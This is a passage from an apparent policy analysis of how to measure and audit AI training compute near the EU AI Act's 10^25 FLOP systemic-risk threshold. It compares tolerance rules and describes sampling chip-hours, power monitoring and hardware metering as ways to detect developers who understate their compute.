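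Whether Thomson Reuters' larger model exceeds the one-third threshold depends partly on how much data the original developer used. Thomson Reuters used 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 15% of the 3.1 × 10^24 estimated for the base model. But that estimate assumes 30 trillion training tokens. If the original developer had used fewer than about 13.5 trillion, Thomson Reuters would have exceeded the threshold with the same amount of training.

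If a modifier can't know or estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission substitutes a fixed figure. For a model with systemic risk, the modifier's threshold becomes a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24. For any other general-purpose model, it becomes a third of 10^23, or 3.3 × 10^22. The substituted figures, 10^25 and 10^23, are roughly the lowest that the original model's category allows, so the uncertainty counts against the modifier, much as it counts against an emissions operator whose readings are missing.

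The substitute threshold can be harsh. If the original model really took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the correct threshold is 10^24, about 30 times higher than the substitute. Unlike the emissions operator, the modifier never had the missing records. A better rule would give the original developer a reason to publish its compute figure and the uncertainty in it. Licences could provide some of that incentive, since Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, already expects original providers to consider new licence terms about modifications.

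### Five possible rules

The table applies five rules to a developer that claims 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and has shown that its measurement is accurate to within 10%, at 95% confidence.

| Rule | Result | Where the rule comes from |
|---|---|---|
| One 30% margin for everyone | The developer does not notify | Published: the Commission's guidelines |
| Tolerance based on the distance to the threshold | The checker can't accept the claim without a better measurement | Inference from audit practice and emissions rules |
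| Guard band below the threshold | The developer must act as if it were over the threshold | Inference from product testing |
| Duties that rise in steps | The developer has the duties of the step below 10^25 | Published in proposals for treaties, but not as a remedy for measurement error |
| Notification in doubt | The developer notifies and reports the range | Inference, using some existing EU procedures |

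A single margin is easy to understand and apply. It also avoids wasting money on precision for models so far from the threshold that even a 30% error wouldn't move them across it. Casper and colleagues want regulators or standards bodies to publish "tolerable error margins", and Erben and colleagues mention an allowed margin of error, but neither group proposes a number for the total.

The margin is just as wide at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP as at 2 × 10^24, which is a problem close to the threshold. Suppose two developers each train a model with 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP. One measures its utilisation correctly and notifies the Commission. The other assumes 40% utilisation when the true value is 50%, estimates 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and doesn't notify. Both estimates are within the margin, but only the more careful developer takes on the systemic-risk duties.

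### A tolerance that shrinks near the threshold

The distance rule drawn from SAB 99 would set the tolerance at the distance from the threshold, and the emissions rules limit measurement uncertainty separately from mistakes. Together, these ideas give a formula for a claim below the threshold:

tolerable misstatement = threshold − claim − measurement uncertainty

When a claim is far from the threshold, an ordinary error limit applies, such as 30% of the claim, as with loan covenants. The table assumes that measurement is accurate to within 10%.

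| Claim | Distance to 10^25 | Measurement uncertainty | Room for mistakes and omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^24 | 0.5 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^24, the ordinary limit |
| 8.0 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 0.8 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24, or 15% of the claim |
| 9.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 0.9 × 10^24 | 0.1 × 10^24, or 1% of the claim |
| 9.5 × 10^24 | 0.5 × 10^24 | 0.95 × 10^24 | none |

This rule concentrates checking where an error could change the developer's duties. A checker could give a claim of 5 × 10^24 a quick review and look much harder for missing activities behind a claim of 9 × 10^24. But above 9.1 × 10^24 the tolerance is zero, and more checking won't help unless the developer can measure its compute more accurately. The formula shows only that such a claim is too close to call, so a second rule is needed to decide what happens next.

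It also has a weakness that auditors would recognise, which is that the tolerance depends on the claim itself. A developer that falsely reports 5 × 10^24 instead of 9.5 × 10^24 gets a looser check. The checker should therefore base the level of scrutiny on something the developer can't easily change, such as the most compute its rented chips could have delivered in the time it had them.

### A guard band below the threshold

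A guard band is a range just below the threshold in which developers must treat an estimate as if it were above it. If the Commission accepted a 5% risk of missing a model above the threshold, it could start the band at 8.0 × 10^24 for estimates accurate to within 30%, or at 9.2 × 10^24 for estimates accurate to within 10%. Developers would then have a reason to measure well, since a more accurate estimate would let them train a larger model without taking on the systemic-risk duties.

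*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises companies and governments to set thresholds for severe AI risks with "adequate margins of safety" to allow for uncertainty in estimating and reducing those risks. It doesn't discuss errors in counting compute, and its argument doesn't automatically apply to them, because missing a model that can help build a weapon is much worse than missing one that is 2% over a compute threshold.

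Few developers would be affected. On the same rough estimate of 15 models a year, about 1.5 a year would fall between 8.0 × 10^24 and the legal threshold, and about one every two years between 9.2 × 10^24 and the threshold. However, some of these models would really be below 10^25, and their developers could fairly complain that the Commission had lowered the threshold without changing the law. The Act lets the Commission adjust the threshold through a binding measure called a delegated act. Changing it through a measurement rule in non-binding guidelines would be hard to defend in court.

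A guard band would also burden small developers more if they can't afford good measurement. A company with 30% accuracy would take on the duties at 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP, while a richer competitor with more accurate measurement could go up to 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

The case for a margin is stronger when the Commission wants to punish a developer for not notifying it. The margin should then be above the threshold, as it is for speeding tickets. If the measurement is accurate to within 10%, the Commission would need an estimate of about 1.09 × 10^25 to be 95% sure that the model's training compute exceeded the threshold. If the measurement is accurate only to within 30%, it would need an estimate of 1.34 × 10^25.

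### Duties that rise in steps

Measurement error matters so much at 10^25 because several demanding duties begin there at once. If the law introduced them at different compute levels, a small error would affect only some of them. For example, a developer might have to register its model at 5 × 10^24, evaluate it at 10^25, and meet the full security requirements at 2 × 10^25.

Some proposed international agreements have such steps. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify compute thresholds. Three of the four require licensing or monitoring above one amount of compute and ban training above a higher one. Two set these thresholds at 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, and the third sets them at 10^22 and 10^24. The higher threshold is 100 times the lower one in each case, so no plausible miscount would take a developer from no duties to a ban, but each threshold still has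 an uncertain range around it.

Adding steps also puts more models close to a threshold. If compute claims are accurate to within 30%, about 27% of the models in a factor-of-ten band are in doubt when the band contains one threshold, and about 80% when it contains three well-separated thresholds. Each doubtful case matters less, but regulators and developers have to argue about more of them. With three thresholds, accuracy to within 10% would reduce the share in doubt to about 26%.

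Some duties are also hard to scale with compute the way a fee can be. For example, a developer can't usefully protect half of its model against theft. Adding new steps would probably require the EU to amend the Act, since the Commission's power to adjust thresholds doesn't obviously let it create new sets of duties.

### Notification in doubt

A developer that can't tell which side of the threshold its model is on could notify the Commission and report the range of its compute estimate. This costs much less than meeting the systemic-risk duties, and the Commission would learn about the models it is most likely to misclassify. Notifying would also give the developer some protection, because it is good evidence that the developer wasn't hiding anything.

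The existing procedure for contesting classification doesn't quite fit a developer whose best estimate is 9.5 × 10^24, because that developer's argument is that its model may not meet the compute requirement at all. A provider that uses the procedure accepts that its model meets the requirement and argues that the model is an exception. The provider can submit benchmark results, capability forecasts and details of the model's design, but must present arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Safety measures don't count as a reason for exemption.

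The Commission would therefore have to say which duties apply while the doubt lasts. Applying all of them would have the same effect as a guard band, while applying none would let a developer notify, delay the measurement, and release the model without evaluating it. One compromise would be to base the duties on the best estimate until a fixed date after training, by which the developer must provide a measurement of agreed accuracy. After that date, any remaining doubt about the developer's own operations would count against the developer, since it controls those records.

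For a model just over the threshold, contesting classification may be easier than the strict wording suggests. The test is whether the model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to change over time. The largest training runs now use perhaps a hundred times the threshold compute, so a developer whose model used 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP has a plausible case. But it could still lose. Technology's Legal Edge, a law-firm blog, points out that the deliberately loose standard gives the Commission broad discretion.

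If a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, the Commission can designate it without proving that the developer miscounted its compute by 2%. The duties then apply from the time the Commission informs the provider, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. But the Commission has to know about the model first. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, which might reveal a tenfold understatement. That approach won't distinguish a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP from one trained with 9 × 10^24, because the two would perform almost identically.

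Extra notifications also take up officials' time. Erben and colleagues already worry that the Commission will have too many models to assess, and their forecasts of the number of models above 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007. One or two doubtful notifications a year would add little to this workload, as long as developers far below the threshold don't start notifying just to be safe. Requiring notification only when the stated range includes 10^25 would limit such precautionary notifications.

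Of the five rules, notification in doubt is the least burdensome for an honest developer, and the Commission still learns about the model. It works best with a limit on measurement uncertainty, because otherwise a developer could keep its case unresolved by measuring badly. It doesn't address developers that hide compute, so checkers would still need a tolerance based on distance from the threshold to decide which unreported models to examine more closely.

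### Is training compute worth this much precision?

Training compute is a loose guide to risk, and critics could fairly ask why anyone should care about an error of 10%. Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a highly capable model while staying below a threshold:

- fine-tuning a smaller model;
- reusing parts of existing models;
- expanding a model;
- using more compute when the model runs.

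The threshold has also stayed at 10^25 while the largest training runs have grown, and Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26. If experts advising the Commission think it should be ten times higher, a 10% error around the present threshold can hardly matter much to safety.

A developer needs to know whether the law applies to it, even if the critics are right about safety. Age is a loose guide to maturity, yet election officials don't make exceptions for 17-year-olds who are nearly 18 or seem sensible. A fixed threshold lets people know whether a rule applies to them and treats similar people alike. The two developers with identical models at 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP can reasonably object if they have different duties because one of them guessed its utilisation.

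The comparison has limits, because checking a birth date costs almost nothing and measuring compute to within 1% may be impossible. The looseness of the proxy is therefore a good reason not to spend heavily on removing the last few per cent of error, and to keep penalties low for honest developers that narrowly miss the threshold. The rule should still be clear, and the Commission could state a confidence level and say who bears the doubt without requiring anyone to buy better instruments.

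It could do so when it reviews the guidelines, which it plans to do as providers gain practical experience with them. A binding rule would take longer. The form reproduced in *MÖVE* tells providers to describe their own method for measuring energy use as long as no delegated act on measurement and calculation methods exists under Article 53(5) of the Act.

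## How could an auditor sample compute records?

A developer that understates its training compute may have recorded some of the training hours as something else, so the auditor has to look for them among the hours that the developer did not assign to the run.

No auditing standard deals with compute, but the test for unrecorded debts offers a model. Auditors sample later payments, where a missing debt would show up. For compute, they could sample from all the other work the developer's chips did, where compute missing from the claim would show up.

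### Listing every chip-hour

A chip-hour is one hour of one chip's time, whether the chip is training a model, serving customers or standing idle. Suppose a developer controlled 10,000 H100 chips for 94 days, or about 22.5 million chip-hours. At 50% utilisation, the chips could have performed 4 × 10^25 operations. The developer assigns 9 × 10^24 of these to the training run and the remaining 3.1 × 10^25 to other work. The auditor samples from that other work.

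The auditor could instead try to account for all of the compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this "compute accounting". A data centre's operator adds up the verified uses of its chips and shows that too little capacity remains for a violation. In the example, the operator would have to verify about 97% of the other work to bring the unexplained part down to 10^24.

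Recomputed activations complicate the sum, according to the same work. An operator that leaves out repeated operations might declare 10^25 operations for a run when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, and the gap could hide other work. Counting chip-hours avoids this problem because an hour spent repeating operations for the run still counts toward it.

Either way, the total has to be right. If the developer really had 10,250 chips, the extra 250 could have performed 10^24 operations in the same 94 days, enough to carry the model from 9 × 10^24 to the threshold. The auditor therefore needs evidence of the total from outside the developer:

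- sellers' invoices, for the chips that the developer bought;
- bills obtained directly from cloud providers, for the chips that it rented;
- electricity records, as a rough check on both.

Cloud providers already collect much of the necessary data for billing. Erben and colleagues warn that these data give only an upper bound on the size of a training run, but that is enough for the auditor here. They note that about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, which makes it hard for a European regulator to demand the data. They suggest encouraging developers to request the data themselves as proof of compliance. This evidence is weaker if the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same group.

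Electricity records are less precise. *How to Catch a GPU* puts the power demand of 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts, so 250 more would add only about 0.25 megawatts. An electricity bill could reveal a second hall full of chips but probably not a few extra racks.

The auditor also has to choose the right period for the list of records. A developer may have generated synthetic data a year before the main run, and the European Commission's rules count the compute used to generate it if the data is private. A list that starts on the first day of the main run would omit that compute.

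### How many hours to check

If 10^24 of the 3.1 × 10^25 operations really belonged to the model, they would make up 3.2% of the other work. The formula from monetary unit sampling, with its factor of 3.0 for 95% confidence, gives the number of chip-hours to select:

n = 3.0 × (3.1 × 10^25) / 10^24 = 93

If the auditor checks 93 randomly chosen chip-hours and finds that all of them did what the records say, the auditor can be 95% confident that less than 10^24 FLOP is hidden in the other work. This assumes that the auditor would recognise any misassigned hour in the sample. If the auditor would recognise only half of them, the sample needs to be twice as large.

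| Claim | Hidden compute that would reach 10^25 | Share of the other work | Selections if the test always works | Selections if it works half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^24 | 14% | 21 | 42 |
| 9.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 3.2% | 93 | 186 |
| 9.5 × 10^24 | 0.5 × 10^24 | 1.6% | 183 | 366 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 0.1 × 10^24 | 0.33% | 903 | 1,806 |

The table understates the sample an auditor would need, because it counts the whole gap between the claim and the threshold as room for hidden work. If the developer's measurement of the run is uncertain by 10%, a claim of 9 × 10^24 leaves room for only 10^23 of omissions, and the sample grows from 93 to 930. For the same reason, the PCAOB expects auditors who sample only part of an account to ordinarily set a lower tolerable misstatement for that part.

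The sample size also depends on the utilisation assumed when converting hours to operations. At 60% utilisation instead of 50%, the hidden work would fit into fewer hours, so the auditor would need about 112 selections instead of 93. To be safe, the auditor should assume the highest utilisation the chips could plausibly have reached.

An auditor can estimate how often the test catches misassigned hours by trying it on hours whose true use is known. Suppose a colleague mixes 20 misassigned hours into the sample and the auditor recognises all 20. The auditor can then be 95% confident that the test catches at least 86% of such hours. Allowing for the ones it could miss raises the number of selections from 93 to about 108. But this measures performance only on the colleague's examples, and a developer that wanted to deceive the auditor might produce harder ones.

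If the auditor finds a misassigned hour, they should trace the whole job it came from. Suppose the job used 4 × 10^23 operations. The corrected claim would be 9.4 × 10^24, which is 6 × 10^23 below 10^25, and a new sample of the remaining work would need 153 clean selections. The auditor should also look for the same mistake in other jobs.

### Why the job matters more than the hour

AI chips are rarely used alone. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, so each hour of that run used more than 16,000 chip-hours on the same task. If one of those chip-hours was recorded in the wrong category, the others probably were too.

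The formula still holds if the auditor draws each chip-hour at random from the whole list. But an auditor might save time by choosing ten jobs and checking nine or ten hours in each. If every job is either entirely right or entirely wrong, those 93 hours provide only ten separate pieces of evidence. Even if larger jobs were more likely to be chosen, the auditor would miss a 3.2% misassignment about 72% of the time.

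An auditor can examine fewer jobs by stratifying, which means dividing the list into groups and treating each differently. Auditors may examine some items individually instead of sampling them, and the PCAOB gives the example of items that could by themselves exceed the tolerable misstatement. In the compute example, those are the jobs of at least 10^24 operations, and there can be no more than 31 of them. Suppose there are 12, which together account for 1.9 × 10^25 operations. The auditor examines all 12 and makes 36 selections from the remaining 1.2 × 10^25, for a total of 48 examinations instead of the 93 needed without stratifying.

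The reduction in examinations is larger when the claim is close to the threshold. Suppose the claim is 9.9 × 10^24 operations, and 60 jobs of at least 10^23 operations each make up 2.6 × 10^25 operations of the other work. The auditor examines those 60 jobs and makes 123 selections from the rest, for a total of 183 examinations instead of 903.

However, a large job takes more work to examine than a single hour. A service that answers customers' questions may run for months on the same chips, and someone could use part of that time for training. The auditor would have to check several periods within the job, not just its name and owner.

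Some categories also deserve more attention than their size suggests. One is hours assigned to another model that is already far above 10^25 FLOP, because the developer can add hours there without changing its duties. Another is work labelled "failed experiment", because the Commission excludes such work from the count only if it did not contribute to the model.

Sampling would work only if developers kept detailed records. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators accept aggregated figures, such as average utilisation and total running time, because per-chip logs become unwieldy in a cluster of 100,000 chips. A developer could still report only aggregated figures if it kept the underlying logs and could produce them for the few hundred hours an auditor selected.

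### What would the auditor check in each hour?

For each selected hour, the auditor would start with the log from the software that assigns jobs to chips, which should identify the job, its owner and its code. The auditor would then look for evidence that the job matched its log entry. For an hour spent serving customers, the evidence might be traffic records and customer bills. For an hour spent training another model, it might be that model's saved weights and its own compute total.

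Researchers have proposed several technical ways to strengthen this evidence. The simplest is to compare the run's hardware-based and architecture-based estimates. Erben and colleagues consider this comparison highly feasible and suggest adding a third estimate based on energy use. However, the comparison doesn't give an auditor any hours to sample, and they acknowledge that it can't detect fraudulent reporting, because the developer supplies the information for the first two estimates.

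The idea of sampling a developer's chips goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes a three-part monitoring system. First, each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory and records a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the snapshot. Second, the developer keeps a "training transcript" for each model, containing the data, settings and intermediate weights. Third, governments track chips from the factory so they know who owns them.

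An inspector picks chips at random and reads their snapshot hashes. The developer must produce a transcript that explains each snapshot, and the inspector checks the transcript by repeating parts of the training. The full check would run on computers that both sides trust, so the developer would not have to reveal its data or weights.

Shavit calculates how many chips to inspect much as an auditor calculates a sample size. To have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP among 100,000 H100s within 30 days of its end, inspectors would need about 771 inspections a year. With 1,000 chips they would need only seven, because the run would occupy a much larger share of them. He estimates that covering the whole world would take 232,000 inspections a year, assuming ten million chips three times as fast as an H100. At 1,000 inspections per person a year, that would require about 232 inspectors,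 compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

These figures don't apply to a claim just below the threshold. A snapshot proves only how much training had taken place when the chip saved it, so if a run ends 2% above the limit, only snapshots from its last stretch show the violation. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the limit. He presents the system as a design with unsolved problems. For example, chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and there is no straightforward way to tell which chips should be saving weights.

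Re-running work could also help auditors check the hours that developers say they spent serving customers. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) calculates how much compute it would take to re-run a random sample of batches, which are groups of requests that a model processes together. Checking 50 batches would take about 0.001% of the daily compute of a service the size of OpenRouter, which passes requests to many different models. For 500 batches of very long texts, the share rises to about 0.16%.

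By the same arithmetic, if 500 sampled batches were all clean, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.6% of the declared batches were false. But a batch can be genuine and still account for less chip time than the developer claims, so the auditor would also need to check that the genuine batches account for all the hours assigned to them.

Auditors could use power data to check every hour instead of a sample. When thousands of chips train a model together, they work in step, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported no known published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power data. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) have since provided some in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, using simulated data. Their method found at least 96% of training runs in facilities that claimed to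 be serving customers, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

That result applies to operators that do not try to hide their training. Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways of hiding it and found one that worked. In its strongest form, it concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. An auditor relying on single observations would then need about 344 selections instead of 93. Over a whole day, however, the detection method still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small-scale tests, an operator hiding this way also needed roughly two to four times as much compute to train an equally good model.

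Tests on real hardware are at an early stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used measurements from an NVIDIA H200 NVL, a data-centre chip, including cases in which training was hidden within work declared as serving customers. A result at that scale can't show how well the method would work across thousands of chips.

Recognising training would not be enough under the EU's rules, because the Commission also counts compute used to generate synthetic data for training. Generating this data is the same kind of computation as answering customers, so power-meter readings could correctly show no training during hours that count. The auditor therefore has to find out what the developer did with the output.

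### Counting operations inside the chip

An auditor could also use the activity counters built into chips. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* estimates utilisation on existing chips from one of these counters and the clock speed. This requires no changes to the training software, so an auditor could get a figure even for jobs whose owners recorded nothing. But engineers designed the counters to find faults and inefficiencies, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates them the weakest of three metering designs against a dishonest operator. It recommends them for domestic regulation where operators cooperate.

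A more ambitious proposal would add a separate processor to each chip, inside an enclosure that would reveal tampering. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how these processors would attach a "receipt" to every intermediate result, stating how much computation had gone into it. The next chip would add its own work to the receipt and pass it on, with safeguards against counting the same operations twice.

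To check for understatement with this method, the auditor would start from the finished model and read the total on its receipt, instead of searching the developer's other work for missing hours. How the developer had labeled those hours in its own records would no longer matter.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, the technical volume of the same proposal, estimate that adding the processors to all leading chip designs would take one to four years. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer begins serious work. Adding the processors to existing chips would be faster, but the result would probably be easier to circumvent.

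*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates cloud billing records, physical inspections and rough power monitoring as ready to use, but rates methods for counting operations on chips and proving what training took place as still needing research. An auditor could therefore list the chip-hours and draw a sample today, but would have to check each selection mostly against ordinary records.

### Questions that a larger sample can't answer

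A sample can show that the developer used an hour of computing time to generate text for a training set. The law determines whether that hour counts toward the model's training compute, and the answer can change if the developer publishes the text. The auditor and the developer need a written list of which activities count before the sample is drawn. Otherwise they will argue about the definition each time the auditor finds a doubtful hour, when both know which answer keeps the model below the threshold.

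The auditor also can't select hours on hardware that is missing from the list. For a claim of 9.9 × 10^24 operations, 25 unlisted H100s running for 94 days could supply the other 10^23 needed to reach 10^25. If they were generating data, they wouldn't have to be part of the main cluster. Satellites are unlikely to find them, since *How to Catch a GPU* reports that satellite detection may fail for facilities below about 10 megawatts.

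Chip ownership records help but are incomplete. The same paper cites work by Epoch AI that linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a company. Most of the rest are probably in ordinary use by smaller firms. But an auditor can't assume that a public database lists all of a developer's purchases, and should ask the sellers directly.

The list will also omit the training of any base model the company took from another developer, even though that training counts towards the EU total.

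Records may also be false from the start. A larger sample doesn't help if all the auditor's evidence comes from the same false log. One partial defence is to lock the records before anyone knows which hours the auditor will choose. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would hash and timestamp all data entering and leaving a cluster. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matched that traffic.

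This would prevent the operator from inventing an explanation afterwards, as long as the device captured all the traffic. The proposal is only a schematic design and explicitly excludes the problem of undeclared hardware.

### How much assurance would an AI audit give?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for auditing AI developers. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on how much access the auditor has and how much they must take on trust. The audits would cover a company's general safety and security practices, with compute records as one source of evidence.

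| Level | Evidence about compute | Can it find undisclosed training runs? | When it could be ready | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | The company's own statements about training | No | Now | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Compute allocation records and samples of training logs | No | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Detailed logs, full compute accounting and continuous monitoring | Yes, if they are large | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
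| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Yes, even fairly small ones | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues made these estimates in January 2026 and called the costs very uncertain. Their dates for the two highest levels depended on large investments starting soon after.

The sampling test would fit at AAL-2, the first level at which the auditor sees how the company allocated its compute. At that level, auditors assume that the areas they sample are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. Random selection from a complete list of chip-hours would remove the need for the first assumption but not the second. An AAL-2 audit could catch a developer that forgot to count its synthetic data, but might not catch one that concealed it.

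Even AAL-3 may be too coarse for a claim near the threshold. Brundage and colleagues expect it to reveal "undisclosed major training runs", and they give as an example the conclusion that no undisclosed run exceeded an agreed size. An extra 10^24 operations spread over several small jobs might not count as a major run. Ruling out that extra compute when the developer may be lying seems to require AAL-4, which doesn't exist yet.

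Audits would also be expensive for developers training models near 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues estimate that training such a model costs roughly $7 million, so an AAL-2 audit could add about a seventh to that cost and an AAL-3 audit perhaps half or more. A check limited to compute should be much cheaper, since the audit estimates cover all of a company's safety practices. Nobody has published a price for a compute-only check.

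Nobody seems to have published an independent audit of a developer's training-compute figure either, although a private one may exist. Brundage and colleagues say that early pilots of AAL-1 have taken place, but auditors at that level take the company's statements largely at face value. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about their models, has indicators for compute, training time and hardware, but a developer can meet them by publishing figures that nobody has checked. Illinois will require audits from 2028, but the auditors won't have to check these figures.
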